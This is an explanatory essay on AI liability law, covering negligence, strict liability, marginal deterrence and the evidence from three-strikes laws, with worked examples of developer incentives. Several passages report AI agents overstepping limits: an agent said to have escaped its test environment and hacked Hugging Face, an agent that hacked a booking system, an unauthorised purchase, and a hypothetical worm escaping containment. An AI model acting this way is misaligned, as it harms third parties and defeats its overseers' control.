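# AI liability and incentives for compliant developers

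## What liability rules are and what it means to reward compliance

AI liability is the legal duty to pay for harm that an artificial intelligence system causes. It can fall on the company that trained the system (the developer), a business that builds a product or service on it (the deployer), or the person who used it. Most of the debate concerns developers, since they decide how much to test a model, what to train it on and whether to release it. Liability rules influence those decisions by changing what each option is likely to cost. Whether that influence is good depends largely on whether a developer that behaves well ends up paying less than one that behaves badly.

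### Liability after harm, regulation before it

Civil liability is one party's legal responsibility to another, as distinct from punishment by the state for a crime. The injured party (the plaintiff) sues the party it holds responsible (the defendant). If the court finds for the plaintiff, it usually orders the defendant to pay money, called damages. Tort law is the branch of civil law that covers injuries other than breaches of contract.

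One very small early AI case began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's customer service chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly told him he could apply for the reduced rate after travelling, and the airline then turned down his claim. Haykel (2025) recounts in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* that a tribunal in British Columbia ruled for Moffatt in February 2024 and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

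Damages like these are meant to compensate the victim and to deter harm, since an airline that expects to pay for wrong answers has a reason to check its chatbot. (Many legal scholars also see tort law as a matter of justice between the two parties, whatever its effects on anyone else.) The victim can be compensated by anyone's payment, but the payment deters only if the payer could have paid less by acting differently.

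Under regulation, a legislature or agency sets a rule in advance, such as a duty to run certain tests before release, and can fine a company that breaks it even if nobody has been harmed. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) compared liability with regulation for the most capable AI models and concluded that liability is a good complement to regulation but a poor substitute for it. Courts can judge each case on its facts, while regulators may struggle to keep their rules current in a fast-moving field. Industry also has a harder time capturing many courts in many states than one central agency. But a plaintiff must trace the harm back to the developer, a lawsuit can take years, and a company cannot pay out more than it has. Some harms, such as election interference, do not cause an injury that any one person can sue over.

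### The main forms of liability

Negligence is the default liability rule in the United States and other common-law countries. Everyone owes others a duty of reasonable care, and a defendant pays only if it breached that duty and the breach caused the injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of researchers who prompt a new model to write a computer worm, which escapes from the test environment and damages millions of machines. The developer would pay under negligence if it failed to take reasonable precautions, while under strict liability it would pay even if its containment was as good as anyone could have made it. American courts apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and are slow to add others.

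Product liability covers companies that sell or distribute a defective product. The think tank Brookings, in *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms*, gives the usual reason for making it strict: consumers have a right to expect safe products, so a manufacturer can owe damages for an unsafe defect without any inquiry into fault. In practice, the doctrine applies strict rules or rules close to negligence, depending on the kind of defect.

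A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one unit of an otherwise sound product line, such as a self-driving car that left the factory with a badly fitted sensor. A design defect affects every unit. A chatbot that tends to confirm the delusions of psychotic users would have a design defect, since every copy shares the tendency. A failure-to-warn claim alleges that the maker did not tell users enough about a danger. In August 2025, a jury found Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. According to Haykel, part of Tesla's share of the fault came from inadequate warnings to the driver about the need to supervise the car.

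American courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the first major tort suit over a modern chatbot, a federal trial court in Florida held in 2025 that the company's chatbots are products. Ramakrishnan (2026) points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that even if other courts follow, product liability will not cover harm from models that a developer uses only internally, because the developer has not sold or distributed them. Negligence does not require a sale or distribution, so it can cover that harm.

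The amount of damages can also follow different rules. Compensatory damages match the loss. Punitive damages are added for outrageous or recklessly indifferent conduct. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks a developer would risk punitive damages if it released a dangerous model and then argued in court that it had been unable to reduce the risk. Statutory damages are sums that a statute sets in advance, so the plaintiff does not have to prove the size of the loss. For example, a 2026 Florida bill proposed to let minors and their guardians sue operators of companion chatbots for up to $10,000 per violation. Under such a rule, the total depends heavily on how many violations a court counts.

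### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, now act on other people's computers. In August 2026, Axios reported in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that this had made liability much more urgent. It described an Australian whose agent allegedly hacked a booking system to get them into a full fitness class, bumping someone else out. In a far more serious case that July, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and spent several days hacking the AI company Hugging Face, according to a letter to OpenAI from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states. Alabama's attorney general then issued a subpoena (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). By then, OpenAI was facing a dozen lawsuits over harms allegedly linked to ChatGPT. According to Axios, a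 core dispute is whether companies should pay for whatever their agents do or only when they failed to take reasonable precautions. Lawmakers have not settled this either. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025, and the European Parliament split in October 2026 over whether to bring it back (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026). A revised EU directive on defective products, which counts software as a product, covers anything companies place on the market after 8 December 2026, the date set in the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*.

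### Compliance and care

Care means taking steps that take money or effort and make harm less likely or less severe. Compliance means meeting a standard that a law, a regulator or a recognised body has set. Under a good standard the two largely overlap, but a developer can do either without the other.

A developer can comply with a safety rule and still be careless. For example, it might pass an outside safety audit in January and receive a certificate valid for a year. If users find a reliable way around its safeguards by April, the developer might do nothing because the certificate is still valid. Haykel, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that new capabilities can make protective measures obsolete within weeks or a few months, perhaps before an audit's term is over. By contrast, a small developer might test its model for months, delay the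 launch to fix what it finds and watch closely for misuse afterwards, but break the law by never publishing a required safety report. Its model may well be safer than the certified developer's.

Care lowers the odds of harm but does not eliminate them. OpenAI had built safeguards into its agent Operator to stop it from making purchases without permission, but in February 2025 the agent spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs. A court that looks only at the outcome cannot tell a careful but unlucky developer from a careless one.

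Courts usually give more weight to a defendant's breach of a statute than to compliance with it. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that if a defendant has broken a statute meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, a court will often treat this as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Obeying the statute is only evidence in the defendant's favour, and a jury may still find that reasonable care required more. A legislature can change this by enacting a compliance defence, under which meeting the standard reduces or removes liability. The strongest version is a safe harbour, which guarantees protection once the developer has met a list of conditions.

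A rule rewards compliance if a developer can expect to pay less by meeting the standard than by ignoring it. The reward can simply be avoiding a penalty. A $1 million fine for skipping a test gives a developer the same reason to run it as a $1 million discount for running it. However, the fine and the discount have different effects on the overall cost of doing business, and therefore on which developers stay in business.

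A reward for compliance is only as good as the standard it is tied to. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that a liability shield conditional on meeting certain rules would weaken the incentive to exceed them, and could freeze safety practice while AI safety is still poorly understood. Rewarding care directly avoids that problem, but it requires someone to judge whether a developer was careful, which is much harder than checking whether it filed a report.

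### Undifferentiated liability

Liability is undifferentiated if its expected cost to the developer does not fall when the developer's conduct improves. The expected cost, or expected sanction, is the probability of having to pay multiplied by the amount. For a developer that takes a level of care *x*, it is

*E(x) = h(x) × q(x) × D(x)*

where *h* is the probability that harm occurs, *q* the probability that the developer has to pay if it does, and *D* the amount. Liability is undifferentiated when *E* stays flat, or even rises, as *x* goes up.

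Strict liability gives developers a reason to take care, even though a court applying it ignores how careful the defendant was. The court's disregard for care affects only *q*. Care still lowers *h*, so a careful developer pays for fewer accidents. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing $100 million of harm, and $2 million of extra testing would cut the chance to 1%. The testing would reduce the developer's expected payment from $5 million to $1 million. That expected saving of $4 million is more than the testing costs, so the developer has good reason to test.

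A no-fault compensation fund pays victims quickly without determining who was to blame. If a legislature financed one by charging every developer $3 million per release, a careless developer would pay $3 million, while a careful one that spent $2 million on testing would pay $5 million in total. The fund would compensate victims either way, but it would give developers no reason to test. A fund that charged more for riskier models would not have this flaw.

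The strict liability result rests on assumptions that can fail. If victims cannot trace the harm to the developer, or if the harm would bankrupt it with or without the testing, some kinds of care may no longer change what the developer pays. Negligence rewards care through *q*, so much of that reward disappears if judges and juries cannot tell good safety practice from bad. Conduct still matters somewhat under strict liability because, as Ramakrishnan notes, evidence of culpable behaviour tends to raise the total damages through punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. The effect on each decision therefore has to be checked separately rather than inferred from the rule's label.

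### The decisions that liability can influence

The most familiar decision that liability can affect is how much care to take. For an AI developer, this includes testing for dangerous behaviour, building safeguards against misuse, monitoring a model in use and protecting it from theft. A standard economic argument is that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Haykel thinks this is often the developer, which controls the system's design, training data and safety protocols, while users generally lack both the expertise and the control. Liability gives a developer a financial reason to test for another month only if the extra testing lowers its expected payment by enough to cover the cost.

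A developer must also decide whether to look for failures and whether to report the ones it finds. Doing so may well increase what it pays in liability, because a record of testing can show both that the company was careful and that it knew of a danger. Both uses appear in the lawsuit over Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. His family alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a single week. OpenAI answered by pointing to its testing, including on users' mental health, and to the safety results it had published. A company's lawyers might reasonably wonder whether the next investigation will help them or the plaintiffs. The question for this decision is therefore whether a developer that searches for problems and discloses them expects to pay less than one that avoids finding out.

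A developer can pay for licences to its training data or copy whatever it can reach, and it can filter out dangerous or private material or leave it in. The resulting liability comes partly from what the finished model does and partly from the copying itself, which can create liability before the model is used. Liability rules reward careful sourcing if it lowers the developer's expected liability on both counts, but not if the developer pays for licences and remains just as exposed.

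Finally, a developer must decide whether and how to release a model. It can keep the model in-house, give access to selected users, offer it to the public through its own servers, or publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download. Publication is the riskier choice because it cannot be undone and the developer can no longer monitor or correct the copies, yet it may lower the developer's expected payment by leaving less evidence. Ramakrishnan observes that if a criminal uses a published model in a cyberattack, the victims will often struggle to prove which model it was, whereas a developer that runs the model on its own servers can log its use. But holding a model back is not always better for society. A useful model benefits many people who never pay its developer, so a rule that charges the developer for every harm can keep good models off the market.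 A liability rule rewards good release decisions if the developer's expected payment falls when it chooses the option that is better for society, which will sometimes be to publish.

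## Marginal deterrence: why penalties should rise with the seriousness of the conduct

A developer that has decided to cut corners still has to choose how far to go. It might shorten its testing by a month or skip testing entirely. Marginal deterrence is the effect that differences in penalties have on this choice. If both options carry the same penalty, the law gives the developer no reason to prefer the milder one.

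### From Montesquieu to Stigler

Drawing on travel books, Montesquieu wrote in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that robbers in China did not kill their victims, because only robbers who murdered received the cruellest punishment. In Russia, he wrote, robbery and murder carried the same penalty, so robbers always killed, since the dead could not testify. In 1764 the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria warned more generally that if two crimes harm society unequally but carry equal punishment, nothing stops people from committing the worse one whenever it benefits them more. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham added in 1789 that the penalty for the greater of two offences must be heavy enough to make a person prefer the lesser.

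The case for maximum penalties grew out of a 1968 article by the economist Gary Becker. A would-be offender weighs the expected punishment, which is $100 for both a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine and a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $10,000 fine. The second takes far fewer police, so it seems that a state that wants to deter crime cheaply should set every penalty as high as possible and spend less on enforcement. Becker avoided this conclusion by counting the offender's gain as a benefit to society, which would make deterring every offence wasteful.

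The economist George Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, an essay first published in 1970, saw no evidence that society values what a murderer or an arsonist gains from the crime. He favored moderate penalties for a different reason, which was that offenders choose how much harm to do. A thief who would lose a hand for taking five dollars might as well take $5,000. "Marginal costs are necessary to marginal deterrence," he wrote. Expected penalties should rise with expected gains, so that a bigger offence never brings a bigger profit.

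### The condition and a worked example

Suppose someone whom the law has failed to deter altogether can commit a less harmful act (L) or a more harmful one (H). Call the private gain from each act *b* and the sanction *s*, and let *p* be the probability of detection, which is the same for both. The offender picks the less harmful act only if

*p × (s_H − s_L) > b_H − b_L*

In other words, the expected extra penalty for the worse act has to exceed the extra profit from it.

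Suppose a developer can release a model carefully, hastily or recklessly. It gains $8 million more from a hasty release than from a careful one, and $12 million more from a reckless one, mostly by getting to market sooner. The table shows the developer's net gain under different expected sanctions (already multiplied by *p*), assuming a careful developer pays no sanction.

| Expected sanction ($ million) | Net gain, reckless | Net gain, hasty | Developer's choice |
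|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 8 | Reckless |
| 5 for either | 7 | 3 | Reckless |
| 10 for reckless, 3 for hasty | 2 | 5 | Hasty |
| 10 for either | 2 | −2 | Reckless |
| 13 for either | −1 | −5 | Careful |

A flat sanction reduces the gains from haste and recklessness by the same amount, so recklessness stays $4 million more profitable at every level. Doubling the sanction from $5 million to $10 million costs the developer more without changing what it does. Raising the penalty for haste alone can even make conduct worse. If the sanctions are $10 million for recklessness and $3 million for haste, raising the second to $10 million leads a hasty developer to become reckless. A flat sanction of $13 million makes neither shortcut worth taking, so flat penalties cause this problem only where they cannot deter both.

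Penalties often cannot rise high enough to deter the most serious conduct, because a developer cannot pay more than it owns. If a developer has a 10% chance of having to pay, an expected sanction of $13 million requires a penalty of $130 million. A developer with only $50 million in assets cannot face an expected sanction above $5 million, however large the penalty. Grading penalties by seriousness could still steer that developer towards haste rather than worse misconduct, but only if the expected sanction for haste fell below $1 million.

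The flat $13 million penalty also works only if courts don't penalize careful developers. Suppose courts mistakenly penalize them often enough that a careful developer expects to pay $2 million. Recklessness would cost it only $1 million, so it would do better by being reckless. Stigler likewise argued that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because it weakens the marginal deterrent to committing it.

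### When the sanction itself need not rise

*Specific Versus General Enforcement of Law* (Shavell, 1991) showed that the case for graded sanctions depends on how the authorities detect violations. A police officer on patrol can catch many kinds of offender, so the same patrols set the odds of detection for all of them. Shavell called this general enforcement. The state needs enough patrols to discourage the gravest acts, for which the sanction is already as high as it can go. Those patrols also catch lesser offenders, so moderate sanctions are enough to deter lesser acts. The best schedule of sanctions starts low, rises with harm and reaches the maximum only for the most harmful conduct.

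Specific enforcement targets one kind of act, as when a unit investigates only tax fraud. Becker's logic applies again here, since the state can save money on each offence separately by combining an extreme sanction with little detection. Under fairly broad assumptions, Shavell found that extreme sanctions are best for every act.

That result covers people who have only one harmful act open to them. Shavell's companion paper, *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts*, deals with people who choose between acts, such as which of two pollutants to discharge into a lake. Under general enforcement, this choice is a reason for an even steeper schedule, which helps steer those who aren't deterred altogether towards the milder pollutant. If enforcement is specific to each act, though, the best sanctions are again equal, because the authorities can raise the expected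 sanction for the worse act by putting more effort into detecting it. In the developer's case, a flat $50 million penalty with a 20% chance of detection for recklessness and a 6% chance for haste gives expected sanctions of $10 million and $3 million, the same as in the graded schedule. The expected sanction therefore has to rise with seriousness, through either a larger penalty or a higher chance of detection.

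Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, studied how fast penalties should rise with harm when people choose among many levels of a harmful activity and the authorities monitor all levels at the same rate. They found that, for less harmful acts, the expected penalty should increase by less than the harm does, and that some very minor acts should be legal.

The developer example shows why. Suppose a hasty release does $3 million of expected harm and carries an expected sanction of $3 million, while a reckless one does $20 million of harm but its sanction cannot exceed $10 million. If the sanction for haste falls to $2.9 million, a few reckless developers will switch to haste. Each switch prevents $17 million of harm, while the developer gives up only about $7 million of gain, so society is about $10 million better off. A few careful developers will also become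 hasty, but only those that gain between $2.9 million and $3 million from it, so society loses at most $100,000 on each.

This reasoning counts the offender's gain as a gain to society, a step Stigler rejected for murder and arson. The step is easier to accept for a company. A developer that releases a useful model early may do some harm, but its revenue partly reflects the benefit to customers of having the model sooner. If that gain counts, the flat $13 million sanction has a drawback, because in the example it would deter a hasty release that gains the developer $8 million and does $3 million of harm.

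### Evidence from three-strikes laws

California's three-strikes law of 1994 looks like a good test of the theory. Roodman (2017) explains the law in *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. A strike was a conviction for a serious or violent felony. One strike doubled the sentence for any later felony. After two strikes, any further felony, even a minor one, brought at least 25 years to life. Someone with two strikes therefore risked much the same sentence for a theft as for an armed robbery.

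The title of Iyengar (2008), *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb*, comes from a saying that dates from when English courts hanged people for stealing either animal. Iyengar studied California's three-strikes law using records of people arrested in Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego during the 1990s. To separate the law's effect from differences between offenders, she compared people who had committed the same crimes in a different order, which she believed gave them different numbers of strikes. She then looked at how the gap between them changed after the law took effect in 1994.

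The results fitted the theory closely. Participation in crime fell by 20% among offenders facing a second strike and by 28% among those facing a third. But third-strike offenders who did commit another crime were 9 percentage points more likely to commit a violent one. They moved away from burglary and theft towards robbery and rape, but not towards murder. Iyengar thought this exception also fitted the theory, because California could still punish murder more severely, with death.

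Even on these figures, the flat penalty did more good than harm within California. Iyengar estimated that lower participation prevented 74,000 violent crimes a year, while the shift in severity added 21,000. She also estimated that offenders who left the state committed about 50,000 crimes elsewhere. The larger violent share did not necessarily mean that anyone had switched to more serious crimes. If the law deterred burglars but not robbers, the remaining crimes would be more violent on average even if no burglar turned to robbery. Iyengar acknowledged that she could not fully separate the two explanations, but she thought the pattern of charges, such as a larger share of rapes accompanied by a burglary or theft charge, suggested at least some switching.

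More fundamentally, Roodman found that the study appears to misread the statute. In one of Iyengar's examples, one offender commits a theft and then a burglary, and another commits a burglary and then a theft. She gave the second offender an extra strike because she understood the statute to count any felony that follows a serious one. But the statute counts only serious or violent felonies, so the theft never adds a strike. People with the same convictions have the same number of strikes whatever the order, and the two groups in her comparison faced the same sentences. The 20%, 28% and 9-point figures are therefore of little value as evidence for or against marginal deterrence.

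Roodman also reanalysed another California study, in which the economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared people who had two strikes with people who had faced two equally serious charges but received only one. Police rearrested the two-strike group about 15% less often. Roodman found that the difference came almost entirely from drug offences and that the groups had differed slightly from the start. Arrests for violent crime were only 1.7% lower in the two-strike group, and arrests for property crime only 1.3% lower. If the flat penalty had weakened marginal deterrence enough to push many thieves into robbery, arrests for violent crime should have risen relative to arrests for property crime. However, each estimate has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so the data can't rule out a sizeable shift.

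A study of homicide suggests the opposite. In *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws*, Marvell and Moody (2001) suspected that criminals who feared a third strike would kill victims and witnesses to avoid capture, much like Montesquieu's Russian robbers. They analysed crime in all 50 states from 1970 to 1998, including the 24 that had adopted three-strikes laws in the mid-1990s. Homicide was falling nationwide, but it fell less in those 24 states. After adjusting for age structure, the economy, prison numbers and other factors, they associated the laws with 10–12% more homicides in the short run and 23–29% more in the long run. Other violent crime hardly changed, as one would expect if criminals were killing to avoid capture.

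These are large effects for laws that most states hardly used. By mid-1998 California had sentenced 4,468 people under its law, but Florida and Georgia had sentenced only about eight per million residents, and most of the others probably fewer. Marvell and Moody replied that criminals may not know how rarely prosecutors use a law, and that very few criminals would have to kill because of the law to produce these effects. Murders are so rare compared with other violent crimes that one extra killing per thousand violent crimes would raise the homicide rate by about 17%.

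The pattern across states is harder to explain. California and Georgia had the harshest laws but showed the smallest increases. Marvell and Moody suggested that deterrence and longer imprisonment might have offset the extra killings in those states. That may be right, but if the theory fits both large and small increases, neither is strong evidence for it. The estimate also depends partly on New York, which had no three-strikes law and saw an exceptional fall in homicide. Excluding New York cuts the short-run effect to 7–8%. Marvell and Moody also cited Shavell's reason for doubt, which is that police pursue murderers harder than robbers. In 1997 police solved 66% of murders and 26% of reported robberies, so a robber who killed a witness usually raised the expected punishment even where the sentence was the same.

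### Steeper penalties and milder crimes

Three-strikes laws made penalties both harsher and flatter, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. *Marginal Deterrence at Work* (Crino, Immordino and Piccolo, 2017) looked directly at how steeply penalties rise. It placed the crimes of 7,963 people from a 2004 survey of American prisoners on the 43-level scale of seriousness in the federal sentencing guidelines. On average, a state's sentences grew by 2.1% with each level, but the increase was much steeper in some states than in others.

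Among the half of states with steeper penalty schedules, a one-standard-deviation increase in steepness was associated with an 8.6% lower average offence level. The flatter half showed no such relationship, possibly because marginal deterrence fails when the extra penalty for a more serious offence is smaller than the extra gain from committing it.

But this is a correlation, and the sample contains only prisoners. A state that locks up many minor offenders will have a less serious average offence in its prisons even if its penalties never influenced anyone's choice of crime. A steep schedule may also draw people into minor crime by punishing it lightly, and the survey includes those people only if they ended up in prison. The study gives the theory some support, but less than similar results from a state that changed only its penalty schedule would.

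### From offenders to companies

None of these studies covered companies, which may well respond to penalties more than burglars do. Roodman concluded that there is little convincing evidence that longer sentences deter crime in the United States today, and he doubted that a potential rapist looks up local conviction rates before attacking. A developer, by contrast, has lawyers who assess the risk of liability before a launch. Stigler listed violations of economic regulations alongside theft and smuggling as offences that people commit for income. But people make a company's decisions, and a manager whose bonus depends on the release date may care little about damages the company might pay years later.

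Companies also differ from burglars in how the law penalises them. A prison sentence rises with the seriousness of the crime only if a legislature or judge makes it do so, but compensation rises automatically with the harm. Strict liability therefore produces the same graded schedule of penalties without anyone having to design it. If a reckless release has a 10% chance of causing a $100 million accident and a hasty one has a 3% chance, the expected sanctions are $10 million and $3 million.

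A penalty is flat when it does not rise with the harm done. If a statute sets one sum for every violation, a developer can pay as much for a missing disclosure as for a missing safeguard. The threat of losing permission to operate is also flat if it applies equally to small and large breaches. Penalties that escalate for repeat offenders, as under three-strikes laws, can have the same effect. *Marginal Deterrence, Escalating Penalties and Enforcement Inconsistency* extends an economic model of repeat offending to show that grading penalties by severity may conflict with escalating them for repetition. For example, if a company's second minor breach already brings the maximum fine, committing a major breach instead would not increase the fine.

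The odds of paying matter as much as the amount, and for AI developers those odds could rise or fall as the conduct gets worse. Spectacular incidents attract investigators, as OpenAI found after its agent hacked Hugging Face. That helps marginal deterrence in the way Shavell described, by making the worse act more likely to be penalized. But some dangerous choices, such as publishing a model's weights, also hide the evidence. If publication halves the chance that a reckless developer has to pay, its expected sanction drops from $10 million to $5 million. Recklessness then leaves it with $7 million, compared with $5 million for haste, so it goes back to being reckless even though the damages for each accident haven't changed.

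## How strict liability and negligence reward care

A developer that would never release a model recklessly still has to decide how much to spend on safety. In 1980 Shavell published *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, which became the standard economic account of how the two rules influence that decision. In his model, a firm spends *x* on care, and an accident that causes a loss *h* then happens with probability *p(x)*, which falls as *x* rises. (Here *p* is the chance of an accident, not of detection.) Society does best at the level of care that minimises

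*x + p(x)h*

which is the cost of care plus the expected harm. A liability rule gets care right if a firm that minimises its own costs chooses the same level.

### One developer under different rules

Suppose a developer's model might cause a $100 million accident. If the developer takes no care, the chance of the accident is 10%. Standard care costs $2 million and cuts the chance to 5%, while high care costs $5 million and cuts it to 1%. The expected harm plus the cost of care is $10 million with no care, $7 million with standard care and $6 million with high care, so high care is best for society. The table shows the developer's own expected total cost, assuming it can afford the damages and courts make no mistakes.

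| Rule ($ million) | No care | Standard care | High care | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 10 | 7 | 6 | High care |
| Negligence, courts require standard care | 10 | 2 | 5 | Standard care |
| Negligence, courts require high care | 10 | 7 | 5 | High care |
| Flat charge of $8 million | 8 | 10 | 13 | No care |

Under strict liability the developer's costs match society's, so it chooses high care without any credit for compliance.

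Under negligence, the outcome depends on how much care courts require. If standard care is enough, a developer that takes it pays a total of $2 million, because it no longer pays for accidents. Another $3 million of care would prevent $4 million of expected harm, but only the victims would benefit. The developer therefore stops at standard care and leaves them with an expected loss of $5 million. If courts require high care, the developer takes high care, and the victims bear only the remaining $1 million.

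Both rules lead to the same care when courts set the standard correctly. Negligence gives the careful developer a bigger advantage over a careless one, $5 million rather than $4 million. But to set the right standard, courts must know what each level of care costs and how much it achieves, whereas under strict liability only the developer needs to know this. Setting the standard much too high does limited damage. If courts demanded $9 million of care, the developer would ignore the standard, still take high care and pay for its accidents, at a total cost of $6 million.

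The flat charge, like equal fees for a compensation fund, gives the developer no reason to take care.

### The decision to release at all

Harm depends both on how carefully a developer acts and on how many risky things it does, which economists call its activity level. Suppose a release earns the developer $5.5 million before safety costs. Under negligence, a developer that takes high care keeps $500,000 after those costs, so it releases the model. Society loses $500,000 overall, because the victims still bear $1 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for that harm and would lose $500,000, so it would hold the model back. Shavell concluded that negligence leads careful firms to do too much of a risky activity and that strict liability corrects this.

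Ramakrishnan illustrates the point with a truck driver who takes a longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles endanger pedestrians, but few judges would let a jury call the driver negligent for choosing that route. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, writes in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that a court will ask whether an SUV driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects courts to be equally narrow about AI, asking whether a company used well-established safety techniques but not whether it was reasonable to build such a system in the first place.

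Ramakrishnan thinks this underrates negligence. Courts don't review the driver's choice of route, partly because social norms accept the ordinary risks of driving, but no such norm covers releasing a dangerous model. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. If courts treated AI models the same way, a developer that released a model not worth its risks would pay for the accidents however carefully it had tested. In the example, the developer's total cost would rise to $6 million, and it would not release the model.

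So negligence law can cover the decision to release a model. But a jury would have to weigh the benefits and risks of the whole release, which is much harder than checking whether the developer ran a particular test. The drug case concerned a product too harmful for any patient, and a model whose harms only slightly exceed its benefits would be a far closer case.

### When nobody knows what courts will require

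The table assumes that the developer can predict the legal standard. Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that uncertainty about the standard can lead firms to take either more or less care. More care makes a finding of negligence less likely, so a firm may do more than the law requires. But a careless firm may also escape liability, which weakens its incentive to take care. Roughly, firms tend to take too much care when there is a little uncertainty and too little when there is a lot.

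Suppose the developer takes high care but juries would still find it negligent half the time. It then expects to pay $5.5 million in total. If $300,000 of extra paperwork would cut the odds of a negligence verdict to 10%, the total would drop to $5.4 million. The developer would pay for the paperwork even if it made the model no safer.

Now suppose juries can barely tell good practice from bad. After an accident, they would hold the developer liable 30% of the time if it took no care, 25% if it took standard care and 20% if it took high care. Its total costs would be $3 million, $3.25 million and $5.2 million respectively, so it would take no care because that costs least. Strict liability would fix this, since juries would no longer have to judge care. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that courts would find strict liability easier to apply than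 negligence in such a technical field.

It is hard to say how uncertain the standard will be for AI. Choi (2024) points out in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that people have tried for years to define reasonable software development, without success. The US standards agency NIST acknowledges that experts do not agree on how to measure the qualities listed in its framework for managing AI risk, such as safety and fairness. But Choi thinks commercial developers may well converge on common practices, because they are few and build their models in similar ways.

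If they do not, he suggests judging them as courts judge doctors, by customary care. A developer would be liable only if it departed from an established practice in the field, and a practice followed by a respectable minority would count. This would make verdicts easier to predict, but it would also tie the law to whatever the industry already does. If the custom is standard care, the developer spends $2 million and the victims are left with $5 million of expected harm. Under ordinary negligence, a jury can find that a whole industry has been careless.

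### Proving fault and causation

Ramakrishnan would deal with some of the uncertainty by changing what plaintiffs have to prove. If a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, he would let the jury infer negligence from the behaviour alone. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. This comes close to strict liability, because a developer that took high care but could never convince a jury would pay $6 million in total, as in the first row of the table.

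One objection to making these cases easier is that negligence suits expose bad conduct. Plaintiffs who must prove fault have to investigate a company's safety procedures and internal debates, and the resulting publicity may deter companies more than the damages do. Ramakrishnan finds this partly persuasive but does not think it justifies putting victims of obvious malfunctions to the extra expense of proving fault. Those victims have reason to investigate anyway, because evidence of wrongdoing can bring punitive damages. The family of Adam Raine, for example, alleged that OpenAI had released its chatbot over the objections of some of its safety researchers.

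A plaintiff in a negligence case must also show that the missing care caused the injury, which lowers what a careless developer pays. If courts require high care, which leaves a 1% risk, a developer that took no care owes damages only for the 9 percentage points of risk that high care would have removed, an expected $9 million. A developer that took standard care owes an expected $4 million. Including the cost of care, the totals are $9 million for no care, $6 million for standard care and $5 million for high care, so high care is still cheapest. But Weil argues that the opacity of AI models will often make causation hard to prove. If plaintiffs could prove it only half the time, the totals would be $4.5 million, $4 million and $5 million, and the developer would choose standard care.

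Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the rules of proof when those rules would otherwise shut out a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. If juries routinely drew that conclusion about AI, high care would be the cheapest option again. The developer's choice in the example therefore depends on whether courts go far enough that AI plaintiffs can prove causation nearly always, rather than half the time.

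### Precautions that nobody has invented yet

Weil argues for strict liability largely because nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. He wants developers to look for new precautions as well as adopt the established ones. Suppose a new safeguard adds $300,000 to the cost of each release and cuts the risk from 1% to 0.5%. Under strict liability, it saves the developer $500,000 in expected damages, so the developer uses it. Under negligence, a developer that already meets the standard would pay $300,000 without reducing its expected damages.

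That would change once courts came to expect the safeguard, but Choi notes that the law does not require a reasonable developer to use cutting-edge research before it is well established in practice. A developer might hesitate to show that a new safeguard works, since success could raise the standard it has to meet. In the model, strict liability clearly does better on this point.

This advantage depends on there being precautions for developers to find. Choi warns that if developers do not know how to prevent harm at a reasonable cost, strict liability works only as a penalty. It would still discourage releases, and he accepts that people who think AI is not ready for the public should prefer strict liability for that reason.

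### Benefits that the developer does not capture

Shavell's result about activity levels assumes that the firm receives the full benefit of what it does. Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that AI developers do not receive the full benefit of their work. Suppose the release that earns $5.5 million also gives the public $3 million of benefits that nobody pays the developer for. After subtracting the cost of care and the remaining harm, society would gain $2.5 million from the release. Under strict liability the developer would lose $500,000 by releasing, so it would not release, while under negligence it would earn $500,000 and go ahead. Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market in this way.

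Weil would rather subsidise the benefits, through grants, tax credits or prizes, than excuse developers from paying for harm. Shavell took the same view in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018). In the example, a $1 million subsidy for the release would be enough.

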